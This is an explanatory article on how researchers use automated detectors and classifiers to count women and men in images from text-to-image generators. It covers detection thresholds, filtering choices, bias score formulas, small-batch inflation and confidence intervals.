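# Counting women and men in AI-generated images with automated detectors

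## What is being counted, and why count it?

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or OpenAI's DALL-E, is a model that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. These models learn from enormous collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. Most use diffusion, which starts from random visual noise and removes it in small steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Each run starts from new noise, so the same prompt produces a different picture each time.

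The prompt "a photo of a judge" does not specify age, hairstyle or gender, so the model has to supply them. Researchers call such a prompt neutral, which here means only that it asks for a person without stating gender. The details the model supplies are its default. A single picture cannot reveal that default, because one male judge could come from a model that draws men every time or from one that draws them half the time.

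Researchers generate many pictures from one prompt and count the women and men. Suppose a generator draws a woman 30% of the time in the long run. Ten pictures could easily include only one woman or as many as five, while a hundred would usually include between 21 and 39. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 10,000 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a person" and another 10,000 for each of 32 professions. Researchers don't look through that many images by hand, so they use software to find the people and label the gender each appears to have.

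### A hundred judges

In an invented batch of 100 pictures for the judge prompt, six contain no person, only a gavel or an empty bench. Another 84 show one person each, of whom 62 look like men, 20 look like women, and two are robed figures seen from behind. The last ten are courtroom scenes with 31 people in total, 19 men and 12 women.

The head count is the number of people detected, in total or by apparent gender. Here it is 115, made up of 81 men, 32 women and two people whose apparent gender is unclear. Excluding those two, 28% of the people are women and 72% are men. The representation gap is the difference between the two shares, about 43 percentage points. Some researchers compare the shares with an even split or with the real workforce instead. Counting only the pictures with a single person would have put women at 24%.

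That calculation combined three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the picture contains people, how many there are, and what gender they appear to be. A program can get any one of these right and another wrong, and a single headline percentage doesn't show which of them it depends on.

An audit's count depends heavily on whether the pictures show the right people. *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Lam, Broderick and colleagues, 2018), an audit of Google's image search for the Pew Research Center, started with 239 job titles. Only 106 of them returned mostly pictures of someone doing the job. Searches for "physical therapist" mostly returned patients, so counting the women in those pictures would have meant counting the wrong people. The team dropped such jobs.

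Researchers who audit generators can avoid the problem by writing the prompt to suit the software. For their images of professions, AlDahoul and colleagues asked for a "closeup headshot facing forward", with the subject looking at the camera, and told the model to avoid cartoons, anime and paintings. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, likewise chose the wording that most reliably produced realistic human faces that weren't covered, blurred or far away. Such prompts produce clean data and settle the first two questions in advance, but the resulting percentages describe posed portraits, which may differ from what a person gets by typing only "judge". When AlDahoul and colleagues tried a prompt for "a happy and healthy family", they left out the gender results because the pictures showed families, not individuals.

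### Apparent gender, and what a gap is

All these counts use perceived gender, which is the gender a viewer or program infers from appearance. In photographs of real people, perceived gender can differ from how the person identifies. A person in a generated image has no gender identity, which is why Naik and Nushi refer only to perceived attributes. People dispute whether software should assign such labels at all, but human viewers tend to agree on them for plain portraits. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (2025), raters viewed 1,200 pictures of hospital executives from three generators and disagreed about gender in one picture and about age in 226.

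Measuring a gap does not settle what the proportions ought to be. In their survey of the field, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often blur this distinction. They reserve "bias" for the measured disparity and "fairness" for the standard used to judge it.

Whether men are overrepresented in generated images can depend on the baseline. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (2026), 69% of the generated eye doctors were men, which is well above an even split but slightly below the 73% share of men in the American profession.

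A head count also leaves out how people are portrayed. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, coded 1,344 images from three platforms and treated representational bias (how often women appear) separately from presentational bias (how stereotyped the portrayals are). A generator could show equal numbers of women and men and still dress and pose them in stereotyped ways. The counts in the following sections cover only how often women and men appear.

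### Where the method came from

Researchers were using this method before AI image generators existed. They first applied it to image search, where the search engine only ranked existing pictures.

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, compared image search results for 45 occupations with the real make-up of the workforce. They found that the results exaggerated stereotypes and somewhat underrepresented women overall. The result for chief executives caught the public's attention. Women were 11% of the people in the top 100 Google results but 27% of American CEOs, as Langston reported in *Who's a CEO?* (2015), an article on the study.

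Pew's audit three years later was larger and relied on software. Lam and colleagues collected more than 10,000 images for 105 jobs and labelled each person in a group photograph separately. Men were 60% of the people pictured and 54% of the people employed in those jobs. The team had trained its own gender classifier, the program that assigns the label, on about 27,000 faces. It was right 95% of the time on test faces held back from training and 88% of the time on a sample of the actual search results. Anyone using a classifier on images unlike those it was trained on should expect a sizeable drop like this. Lam and colleagues had also set Google's filter to photographs to keep out animated and computer-generated pictures, which is impossible in an audit of AI images.

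Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images*, a 2019 essay, is more open about the difficulties than most papers in this area. Pew's researchers trained more than 2,000 models and compared eight training sets of equal size, each with as many women as men. All eight resulting models recognised one gender better than the other, and six were better with men. The researchers could not always explain why.

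They also warn that a model with 76% overall accuracy may label 93% of men correctly but only 60% of women. Given an evenly split set of pictures, that model would label about a third of them as women, even though half of them show women.

The first audits of generators followed in 2022 and 2023. According to Naik and Nushi, Cho and colleagues used neutral occupation prompts and both human and automated labels, and found that Stable Diffusion was more prone to converge on one gender or skin tone than minDALL-E, a small open model. Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 images for each of ten occupations and reported that Stable Diffusion amplified stereotypes.

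Naik and Nushi compared two generators, DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion, with labour statistics and image search results. In several occupations, the generators' gender split was more lopsided than in either source. DALL-E 2 showed almost no women as chief executives, and Stable Diffusion showed almost no men as nurses. Newer models have since replaced the ones in those audits, so the percentages should not be read as describing a current generator. The procedure is less dated than the numbers. Researchers give a generator a neutral prompt, produce many images, label each person, and compare the results.

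### Does it matter who appears?

The gender a model shows by default matters even though a user who wants a female judge can usually get one by asking. Naik and Nushi found that image quality was generally higher when a prompt named the gender the model already favoured for an occupation than when it named the other. Also, most people who see a generated picture did not write the prompt. They come across the picture in an advertisement, a slide deck or a news feed.

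The main worry is that these viewers take the pictures as evidence about the world. Kay and colleagues had found that changing the gender mix in search results can shift people's estimates of who does a job. AlDahoul and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment to test whether AI-generated faces have the same effect. They recruited American residents whose first language was English through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. One of the four studies concerned gender.

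In the gender study, each participant saw six generated faces from one profession: accountants, mathematicians or tailors. Some participants saw six men, generated by Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 version of the model. Others saw three men and three women, generated by a version that the researchers had adjusted to balance its output. Each set included one face from each of six racial groups, so that race would not affect the comparison. The researchers told some participants that the pictures were AI-generated and others that an artist had made them. Participants answered a few questions about each face, including what gender they perceived it to be, and then estimated what percentage of people in that profession in the United States are men. A separate group of 135 people gave the same estimate without seeing any pictures.

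Compared with that group, people who had seen six men gave higher estimates of the male share, and people who had seen the balanced set gave lower ones. Telling participants that the pictures came from an AI made no significant difference.

AlDahoul and colleagues present box plots and significance tests in their preprint, but they do not report effect sizes for the shift or how many people saw each set of pictures. The figure of 135 comes from their planning. They judged it enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect, meaning half a standard deviation. They could easily have missed a smaller effect, which matters most for the AI label, where they found no effect.

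The all-male set was close to what the model produced for these professions. By the researchers' counts, about 9% of Stable Diffusion XL's accountants were women, as were 4% of its mathematicians and under 1% of its tailors. At those rates, a user asking for six accountants would get six men more than half the time, and one asking for six tailors would nearly always get six men. Women made up 35% of its teachers, so six teachers would all be men about 7% of the time. The experiment therefore applies to the most lopsided defaults, and we can only guess whether a milder gap would affect anyone.

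The study has other limits. Participants gave their estimates minutes after noting the gender of six faces in a row, and some may have treated the pictures as a hint about the expected answer. The researchers did not retest them a week later, so we don't know whether any effect lasted. They also counted a lower estimate of men as less bias, without checking whether it was closer to the true figure. Finally, estimating the percentage of accountants who are men is very different from deciding whom to hire.

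In a second experiment, Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked participants 100 times which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were always a man and a woman from each of three groups: White, Asian and Black. Participants then saw Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. The share of choices going to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract fractal patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was moderate, at just under half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.46).

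That result mixes gender with race, however. The combined share of choices going to the three groups of men rose from 53.7% to 58.4%, entirely because White men were chosen more often. Asian and Black men were each chosen slightly less often than before. The effect was also immediate, like the one AlDahoul and colleagues measured. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long it lasts, but they point out that even a passing effect could add up when so many people see such images every day.

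## How does software turn a picture into a count?

Some audits use one program to find the people in a picture and another to label their gender, while others give the whole picture to a single model. Researchers must decide which part of the picture to label, which pictures to leave out and, if they look for people first, which detections to accept. Papers often cover these decisions in a sentence or two, although any of them can change the result.

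Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) describe their steps more fully than most in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They assembled 3,217 neutral prompts about everyday activities, places, objects and occupations, and made five versions of each by replacing "a person" with phrases such as "someone" or "a colleague". Five freely available generators, two from the Flux family and three from the Stable Diffusion 3 family, each produced 40 pictures for every version, for a total of 3,217,000.

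### Finding the people

A program called a detector finds the people in the picture. It draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person or face it finds and gives each box a confidence score. It does not assign a gender. According to Google's *Face Detection*, a public summary of one such program, the output consists of boxes, facial landmarks, head angle and confidence scores, with no demographic information.

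Face detectors look only for faces, so they miss anyone facing away. Amazon's face-detection service works best on faces seen from the front and may miss turned or partly hidden faces, or give them lower confidence scores, according to AWS's documentation, *Rekognition / Client / detect_faces*. Person detectors look for whole figures, so they can find someone seen from behind. Girrbach and colleagues used one called YOLOv10, from a widely used family of object-detection programs.

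Researchers set a confidence threshold and discard every box that scores below it. Suppose a detector looking at a courtroom picture gives the box around the judge a score of 0.95, the box around a clerk with her back turned 0.55, and the box around a marble statue 0.35. A threshold of 0.3 gives a head count of three, 0.5 gives two, and 0.6 gives one. High thresholds tend to remove people who are small, blurred or turned away, while low ones let in statues and portraits. Raising the threshold changes the female share only if the discarded boxes contain a different mix of women and men from the rest, which could easily happen if a generator tends to put one gender in the background.

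Many detectors also draw several boxes around the same person. To remove the duplicates, the software usually compares boxes in pairs, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If the result exceeds a limit, often about 0.5, the software keeps the box with the higher score and deletes the other.

If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and one sits 20 pixels to the right of the other, their overlap is 0.67 and the rule treats them as one person. If it sits 60 pixels to the right, the overlap is 0.25 and both boxes stay. A limit of 0.2 would delete one of the boxes in the second case, even if they marked two people standing shoulder to shoulder. A limit of 0.8 would keep both boxes in the first case and count one person twice. The rule rarely removes anyone from a portrait of one person, but it can remove people from crowded pictures. YOLOv10 was trained to produce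 a single box per object, so it does not need this step.

Image size can also affect the count. Doubango's *Face detection*, a software company's guide to its own product, states that its detector may miss faces smaller than 16 pixels and that shrinking a picture can push faces under that limit. Girrbach and colleagues reduced all their pictures to 512 by 512 pixels, half the width and height at which four of the five generators had produced them. A background face 30 pixels wide in one of those pictures would have shrunk to 15. Their detector looked for whole figures, which are larger than faces, but the classifier still had to rely on the detail that remained.

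YOLOv10 detected 5,675,715 people in the 3.2 million pictures, about 1.8 per picture. Girrbach and colleagues do not report their confidence threshold, so it is hard to know how many doubtful background figures that total includes.

Some generators also produce pictures that are harder for a detector to read. Mannering (2023), in *Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection*, ran an older detector, YOLOv3, on 1,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion and 1,000 from DALL-E mini, a small early generator. The detector found 997 people in the Stable Diffusion pictures and 883 in the DALL-E mini pictures, where many objects were ambiguous. A difference in head count between two generators may therefore be partly due to how clear their pictures are.

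Mannering also asked whether YOLO might miss objects more often when they appear with one gender. It might also miss people of one gender more often. Half of Mannering's prompts specified a man or boy and half a woman or girl, and YOLOv3 found slightly more people in the female half for both generators. The counts were 515 against 482 for Stable Diffusion and 459 against 424 for DALL-E mini. Differences of that size could be due to chance, or the female prompts may have produced more bystanders. Checking the detector properly would require counting the people by eye.

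### Cropping and labelling

Girrbach and colleagues next cropped each detected person out of the picture and passed the crop to InternVL2-8B. This vision-language model is trained on images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. They asked it "What is the gender of the person in the image?" and required it to reply with the letter of one of three options: female, male or "unclear/cannot tell". They shuffled which letter went with which option because such models can pick one letter, such as A, more often than the others, regardless of the option it labels.

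The pictures were cropped because the background can sway the label. Suppose a generator draws a figure of ambiguous gender beside a car. A classifier given the whole scene may label the figure male because of the car. The label would then count as evidence that the generator associates cars with men, even though the association came partly from the classifier. This risk is serious in an audit of everyday situations, because the setting is what varies between prompts.

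Cropping also shows which person the question is about. It can't remove every clue, because a box around a mechanic may still include a spanner, overalls and part of the car.

Without an "unclear" option, a classifier has to label every blurred figure a woman or a man. Girrbach and colleagues looked at a sample of the pictures in which nobody had received a clear label. They found people in shadow, hidden by clothing, far away or out of focus, as well as infants, isolated body parts and non-human creatures.

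To check whether some of these figures might look nonbinary, the researchers repeated the labelling with "nonbinary" as a fourth option. InternVL2-8B used it for only 332 of the 5.7 million boxes. The researchers point out that vision-language models rarely give that answer, so the low count is weak evidence about the pictures.

### What the classifiers work from

No standard classifier exists for this task. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) surveys the field and lists face classifiers, phrase matching, question answering and human raters among the methods researchers have used. The automated methods differ in how much of the picture they use, so they also differ in what they do when no face is visible.

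In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran seven detectors on the same 6,000 pictures. The pictures came from three generators, and every prompt asked for "one real person". Two annotators first labelled each picture by hand. They judged 12.5% of the pictures unusable and called the rest clear. The unusable pictures showed several people, nobody, or someone whose gender the annotators could not make out, often because the face was hidden or blurred.

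#### Face models

FairFace, InsightFace, DeepFace and Face++ all start by looking for a face. A neural network then computes a score for each gender from the face alone, and the program assigns the label with the higher score. If they find no face, these programs normally return no label, so a judge seen from behind is not counted.

FairFace, named after the collection of photographs used to train it, also estimates age and race. InsightFace is another free package for analysing faces. Face++ is an online service from the Chinese company Megvii, so researchers have to upload their pictures and cannot inspect the model. Lyu and colleagues could not get any predictions from Face++ for the pictures made by Stable Diffusion 3.

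These programs differ in accuracy. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compared three of them on the same generated faces. FairFace correctly labelled nearly all the women from one generator, while DeepFace correctly labelled only about half.

DeepFace is a free package that offers several face detectors and classifiers for age, gender, race and emotion. Its developers built the gender classifier by retraining VGG-Face, an older face-recognition network. The default detector, OpenCV, is fast, but the developers recommend the slower RetinaFace or MTCNN to users who care more about accuracy. Two researchers who both report using DeepFace can therefore find different numbers of faces in the same pictures if they chose different detectors.

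By default, DeepFace stops with an error when it finds no face. Users processing thousands of pictures can avoid these interruptions by setting an option called enforce_detection to False. The software then treats the entire picture as a face. DeepFace's own tests include a completely black square, which triggers an error by default. With enforcement off, the software returns the coordinates of a "facial area" and a list of 4,096 numbers meant to describe the face. The gender classifier has only two labels, man and woman, so an audit run with enforcement off would count a picture of a gavel as one or the other.

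Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used this setting to label 8,100 pictures of people in 20 occupations. They write that faces were detected in all 8,100, but they do not explain how they checked, and with enforcement off, a label does not show that a picture contains a face. There is some reason to doubt the claim, because one of their generators was Stable Diffusion XL, and Lyu and colleagues judged 18% of that model's pictures unusable. Some of those pictures showed several people, but others showed no face.

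Gupta and Brown compared the labels for 50 pictures with one author's judgement, and 48 matched. A sample of 50 could easily contain only one or two faceless pictures even if there were hundreds in the full set. Their effect on the count depends on how DeepFace labels them. If a generator produced equal numbers of women and men, but a tenth of its pictures had no face and DeepFace labelled all of those as men, the audit would report 55% men.

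#### Face and body together

The classifier in *MiVOLO* (Kuprashevich and Tolstykh, 2023) uses two crops, one of the face and one of the whole person, and can still estimate age and gender when the face isn't visible.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), which uses the second version of MiVOLO to estimate children's ages, explains how the model combines the face and body crops. The network first processes the crops separately. Then, for each part of the face, it calculates how relevant each part of the body is and blends in information from the body in those proportions. It does the same for each part of the body, using information from the face. Posture and clothing can therefore help it label a small or averted face, and it can use the body alone if the face is missing.

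MiVOLO counts people whom a face model would miss, but its label may depend on their clothes. If a generator tends to put women in skirts and men in suits, MiVOLO will usually label the typical figure correctly, but it may mislabel a woman in a suit who has turned away from the viewer.

#### Matching a picture to a phrase

CLIP is a vision-language model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. It converts each into a list of numbers and computes how similar the lists are. Lyu and colleagues compared every picture with two phrases, "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and took the better match as the label. Used this simply, CLIP uses the whole scene and always produces a label, even for a picture of an empty courtroom.

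Researchers have tried two ways of making CLIP leave such pictures out. One first requires a face detector to find a face, then rejects the picture if CLIP's confidence in the winning label is below 90%. This threshold is strict. In the standard setup, the software multiplies the difference between the two similarity scores by 100 before converting it into a probability, so a picture with a lead of 0.02 gets a confidence of 88% and is rejected.

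The other version adds more phrases. It discards any picture that matches "a photo of an object" better than a photo of a person, then compares the remaining pictures with three descriptions: someone who looks like a man, someone who looks like a woman, and a person of uncertain gender. The software labels a picture "uncertain" only if the third description fits best, which isn't the same as having too little information to decide.

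#### Answering a question

BLIP-2, like InternVL2-8B, can answer a question about a picture. Lyu and colleagues gave it whole pictures and asked whether the person looked male or female, with no "unclear" option. It gave a usable answer for 64% of the clear pictures and 62% of the unusable ones, so a missing answer was almost no help in judging whether the gender was visible.

A question-answering model does not need to find a face. When there isn't one, its response depends on the question, the permitted answers and how the image is cropped. Girrbach and colleagues gave InternVL2-8B images cropped to a single person and allowed it to decline to answer. Lyu and colleagues tested BLIP-2 without single-person crops or an option to decline.

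### Which pictures get a label

The next table shows how well each method in Lyu and colleagues' test separated clear pictures from unusable ones. A perfect method would score 100% in both columns.

| Method | Part of the picture it labels | Clear pictures kept | Unusable pictures left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, two phrases | Whole scene | 100% | 0% |
| CLIP, 90% threshold | Whole scene, after a face check | 19% | 98% |
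| CLIP, with "uncertain" | Whole scene | 66% | 45% |
| BLIP-2 | Whole scene | 64% | 38% |
| MiVOLO | Face and figure | 99% | 15% |
| Face++ | Face | 98% | 71% |
| FairFace | Face | 98% | 72% |
| Lyu and colleagues' combined method | Figure, after a face check | 98% | 83% |

The 90% threshold removed nearly all the unusable pictures, but it also removed 4,244 clear ones, four-fifths of all the clear pictures. The resulting count overstated the gender imbalance for all three generators, whereas losing as many clear pictures at random would only have made the count less precise.

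MiVOLO's 15% looks worse than it is, because the annotators set aside people whose faces they could not see, and MiVOLO's designers built it to label such people. Labeling them is a failure only if the researcher wants to leave them out of the count.

Lyu and colleagues built their combined method from the parts that had worked best. A face detector removes pictures without a clear face. A person detector, YOLOv8, then draws a box around each person, and the software drops the picture if the second-largest box has more than half the area of the largest. This rule would remove a picture of two judges side by side, but it would keep a picture of a judge with a small clerk in the distance and count it as one person. For the pictures that remain, the software crops the main person and uses CLIP to choose the label.

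Among the methods that kept most of the clear pictures, this one left out the most unusable ones because of the face check and the size rule. But Lyu and colleagues designed it after studying the errors on these 6,000 pictures and tested it on the same set, so it may do less well on new pictures.

### Letting several models vote

Researchers can combine several classifiers rather than trust one. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) studied whether a word's grammatical gender affects the gender of the people a generator draws. For example, the French word for a guard, *une sentinelle*, is feminine, although people tend to picture a man. The study covered 28,800 pictures from DALL-E 3, Ideogram and Flux.

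Three vision-language models, BLIP-2, LLaVA and Qwen-VL, each labelled the whole picture as male, female or neither. The picture received the label that at least two models chose, or "neither" if all three differed. The researchers excluded the "neither" pictures when they calculated the shares of women and men.

Voting can remove many errors when the models make different mistakes. If three classifiers each pick the correct one of two labels 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. Real models are trained on similar collections of web pictures, so their errors are probably related. All three models in this study also processed the same background. If a kitchen makes each of them more likely to output "female", the vote will repeat the mistake, and their agreement will make it look more certain.

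The "neither" answer also covers both pictures in which the models detected no clear gender and pictures on which their results differed. None of the three answers fits a picture of a woman and a man together. Saeed and colleagues limited this problem by requesting a single human in every prompt. They also found significantly more "neither" pictures for prompts in languages with grammatical gender than for the neutral versions, so their main comparison left out more of the first group. They report that their conclusions held when they took these pictures into account.

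Researchers can also check several classifiers against one another without having them vote. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) relies on FairFace for its results and tests it against CLIP and DeepFace on 1,832 generated faces. The prompts specified everyone's gender and race, as in "a group of three Black women", so the researchers knew which label to expect. This comparison can show that one classifier is weaker than the others, but it assumes that the generator followed the prompt.

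### From labels to a total

Finally, researchers turn the labels for people into the number they report. *Spatially Gated* kept a picture only if the detector found exactly as many faces as the prompt requested. This guards against empty or badly drawn scenes, but it also fixes the head count in advance, so the remaining pictures can't show how often the generator adds or omits someone.

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used DeepFace with the RetinaFace detector and labelled only the largest face in each picture, so each picture adds at most one person to the count, however many it shows. Balestri kept only pictures with a detectable face, which all 3,200 had. The prompts included the word "photorealistic", which probably made faces easier to detect.

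Girrbach and colleagues also counted pictures, but they used the labels for everyone in them. They removed a picture if it contained no person, if nobody in it had a clear gender, or if it showed at least one woman and one man. A picture of three women counted once as female, and so did a picture of one woman with blurred figures behind her.

Each generator had produced 200 pictures per prompt. If fewer than 100 remained after the earlier filtering, the researchers dropped that prompt for that generator to avoid estimating a female share from too few pictures.

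Girrbach and colleagues kept 2,293,295 pictures, or 71% of the total. Of the 923,705 they removed, 302,829 had people in them but nobody with a clear gender. The other 620,876 had no people, showed women and men together, or belonged to a prompt with too few usable pictures. They do not give separate figures for these three reasons.

The share of pictures kept varied widely by category. The reported figures work out to 94% for occupations, 76% for places, 64% for objects and 62% for activities. Some of the activities involve a second person, such as going for lunch and frozen yogurt with a friend. The remaining activity pictures therefore lean towards things people do alone or with others of their own gender.

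The filter also left different prompts for different generators. Of the 500 prompts about objects, 476 remained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 395 for Flux, so comparing their averages would partly compare different objects. When Girrbach and colleagues tested how closely the generators' results agreed, they used only the prompts that remained for all five.

The invented batch of 100 judge pictures shows how much these rules can change the count. Suppose all ten courtroom scenes include both women and men, and the software makes no mistakes with visible faces. Counting every person with a clear gender gives 113 people, 28% of them women. Girrbach and colleagues' rules leave 82 pictures, 24% of them labelled female. Labelling only the largest face gives 92 pictures, and the female share could be from 22% to 33%, depending on whose face is largest in the courtroom scenes. CLIP with two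 phrases would label all 100 pictures, including the six that contain only a gavel or an empty bench.

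## How is a gap calculated, and compared with what?

To get a gap from the labels, researchers have to choose a formula and something to compare the result with. Either choice can change what an audit appears to show.

Suppose a generator produces ten pictures of a judge. Six show one man, two show one woman, and two show a courtroom with one woman and four men. Girrbach and colleagues' rules exclude the two courtroom pictures because they show both women and men. Two of the remaining eight show a woman, so the female share of images is 25%. All ten pictures together show four women and 14 men, so the female share of people is 4 out of 18, or 22%. Women appear in four of the ten pictures, or 40%. That figure is easy to misread as a share, but men appear in eight of the ten, or 80%, so the two percentages add up to 120%.

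### The formulas

In the table, F and M are the numbers of pictures labelled female and male, w and m are the numbers of women and men detected across all the pictures, and "abs" means ignoring any minus sign. The workforce figure comes from Gupta and Brown, who put women at 34% of American judges in 2023.

| Measure | Formula | Ten judge pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Female share of images | F / (F + M) | 25% |
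| Female share of people | w / (w + m) | 22% |
| Signed prompt bias score | (M − F) / (M + F) | +0.50 |
| Absolute model bias score | abs(M − F) / (M + F), averaged over all prompts | 0.50 |
| Distance from 50% | abs(male percentage − 50) | 25 points |
| Difference from the workforce share | female percentage − workforce female percentage | −9 points |

In Lyu and colleagues' version, the signed score runs from −1, when every picture shows a woman, to +1, when every picture shows a man. They took the score from *DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022), where −1 means all men and +1 means all women, so anyone comparing the two papers has to reverse the sign of one paper's scores.

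For a single prompt, several of these measures are the same number on different scales. If the female share of images is f, the signed score is 1 − 2f, and the absolute score is that number without its sign. The distance from 50%, in percentage points, is 50 times the absolute score. Cho and colleagues also report a mean absolute deviation, which runs from 0 to 0.5 and is half the absolute score.

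Signed and absolute scores can lead to different conclusions when researchers average them over many prompts. If a generator draws only men as engineers and only women as nurses, its signed scores are +1 and −1, which average to zero, while its absolute scores average 1. Researchers can use the signed average to see which gender predominates overall and the absolute average to see how lopsided the images for a typical prompt are.

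The score also depends on how the results from different prompts are combined. Lyu and colleagues adapted their absolute score from a formula that Bansal, Yin and colleagues published in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (2022). Bansal and colleagues added up the differences for all prompts and divided by the total number of usable pictures, whereas Lyu and colleagues scored each prompt separately and averaged the scores. Suppose one prompt leaves 20 usable pictures, all of men, and another leaves only four, two of each gender. Averaging the scores gives 0.5. Bansal and colleagues' formula gives 20 divided by 24, or 0.83, because most of the pictures came from the all-male prompt.

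### Small batches exaggerate the absolute score

A generator that is equally likely to draw a woman or a man will often produce unequal numbers in a small batch, and the absolute score counts any surplus as bias, whichever gender it favours. With batches of two pictures, about half will contain one woman and one man and score 0, while the rest will contain two people of the same gender and score 1. The average score is therefore about 0.5, even though the generator is balanced.

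The same calculation works for 20 pictures. A 10–10 split has a probability of 17.6% and a score of 0. An 11–9 split, in either direction, has a probability of 32.0% and a score of 0.1. For 12–8 the figures are 24.0% and 0.2, and for 13–7 they are 14.8% and 0.3. Multiplying every score by its probability, all the way to 20–0, and adding the results gives an average of 0.176. For any even number of pictures n, the sum simplifies to:

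average score = C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ ≈ 0.8 / √n

Here C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the pictures. For 20 pictures, the exact formula gives 184,756 divided by 1,048,576, or about 0.18. The average falls to 0.08 with 100 pictures and 0.04 with 400, so halving it takes four times as many pictures.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved the general result in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. They studied differences in a model's accuracy between groups of people, but their proof applies to any measure that averages absolute differences. Chance errors above and below the true value would normally cancel, but taking absolute values prevents that.

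The inflation is worst for generators that are close to balanced. If a generator draws women 40% of the time, its true score is 0.20, but batches of 20 images average 0.24. If it draws women 10% of the time, its true score is 0.80 and the batches average almost exactly 0.80, because women hardly ever outnumber men in a batch. Small batches therefore make a fairly balanced generator look more like a lopsided one.

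Cho and colleagues generated nine pictures per prompt, so the most balanced result possible for any prompt was five of one gender and four of the other. If they averaged their deviation measure prompt by prompt, as their figures suggest, a generator equally likely to produce a man or a woman would have scored about 0.14 by chance. The least skewed of their three generators, minDALL-E, scored 0.20. Its pictures leaned male on average, but much of its score may be noise.

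Lyu and colleagues used 20 pictures per prompt and treated a signed score above 0.2 or below -0.2 as a strong tendency towards one gender. A generator equally likely to show a woman or a man in each picture would pass that threshold by chance on about a quarter of prompts. Nearly 90% of their results passed it, far more than chance would produce, but a score just past the threshold is weak evidence of a tendency on any single prompt.

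Small batches may also partly explain why CLIP's 90% threshold overstated the scores. In Lyu and colleagues' test, the threshold left only about three clear pictures per prompt for each generator. If it had discarded the others at random, the female share would still have been right on average, but the absolute score would have risen. The errors fit this explanation, since the method overstated the least skewed generator's score by 27% and the other two by about 9%.

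Lum and colleagues show that resampling the pictures inflates the score further, because each resample adds new noise to the noise already in the batch. They recommend measuring spread with squared differences, because researchers can then calculate the expected contribution of chance and subtract it. For the signed score s, this means replacing s² with (ns² − 1)/(n − 1) and averaging over prompts. For a balanced generator, the corrected values average zero at any batch size.

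Gupta and Brown measured sensitivity to wording by taking the standard deviation of the male share across five versions of each prompt, with 20 pictures per version. For an occupation that is about three-quarters male, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 9 points. Their averages for the four generators were between 9.6 and 13.3 points. Chance matters less for occupations that are nearly all male, so some of the sensitivity is probably real, but this measure overstates it.

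### How far can chance move a share?

Unlike the absolute score, the female share is right on average at any batch size, but the share in a single batch can still be far from the long-run share. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for researchers who test language models, and they apply equally well to pictures. If a share p comes from n independent pictures, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. For a share near 50%, that is about 22 points either way with 20 pictures, 10 points with 100, and 5 points with 400. Ten women in 20 pictures is therefore compatible with a long-run share from 28% to 72%.

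This formula fails at the extremes. If all 20 pictures show men, it gives an interval of zero width, implying certainty that the generator never draws women. But a generator that draws women 14% of the time would still produce only men in about 5% of 20-picture batches. Wilson's interval, a common alternative, handles such cases better.

Comparing two generators takes more pictures than describing one, because both female shares are uncertain. With 100 pictures from each generator and shares near 50%, the shares have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends giving both models the same set of questions and analysing the difference on each one. For image generators, that means comparing the female shares prompt by prompt. This removes much of the noise if the same prompts tend to produce men in both generators.

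#### People in the same picture

All these intervals assume independent observations, but people in the same picture are not independent because the generator creates them together. Suppose 20 pictures each show five people, and every group is either all women or all men. Treating the 100 people as independent gives an interval of about 10 points either way. But only the 20 pictures are independent, so the interval should be about 22 points either way. Miller describes the same problem in reading tests with several questions about one passage. Accounting for it tripled the standard error on one such test.

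Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the answer depends on how the data were collected, including whether researchers sampled whole groups first. Auditors sample pictures rather than individual people, so the picture is the natural unit for clustering.

Researchers can account for this by resampling whole pictures. They would draw ten pictures at random from the ten judge pictures, allowing repeats, keep everyone in each picture drawn, and recalculate the female share of people. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

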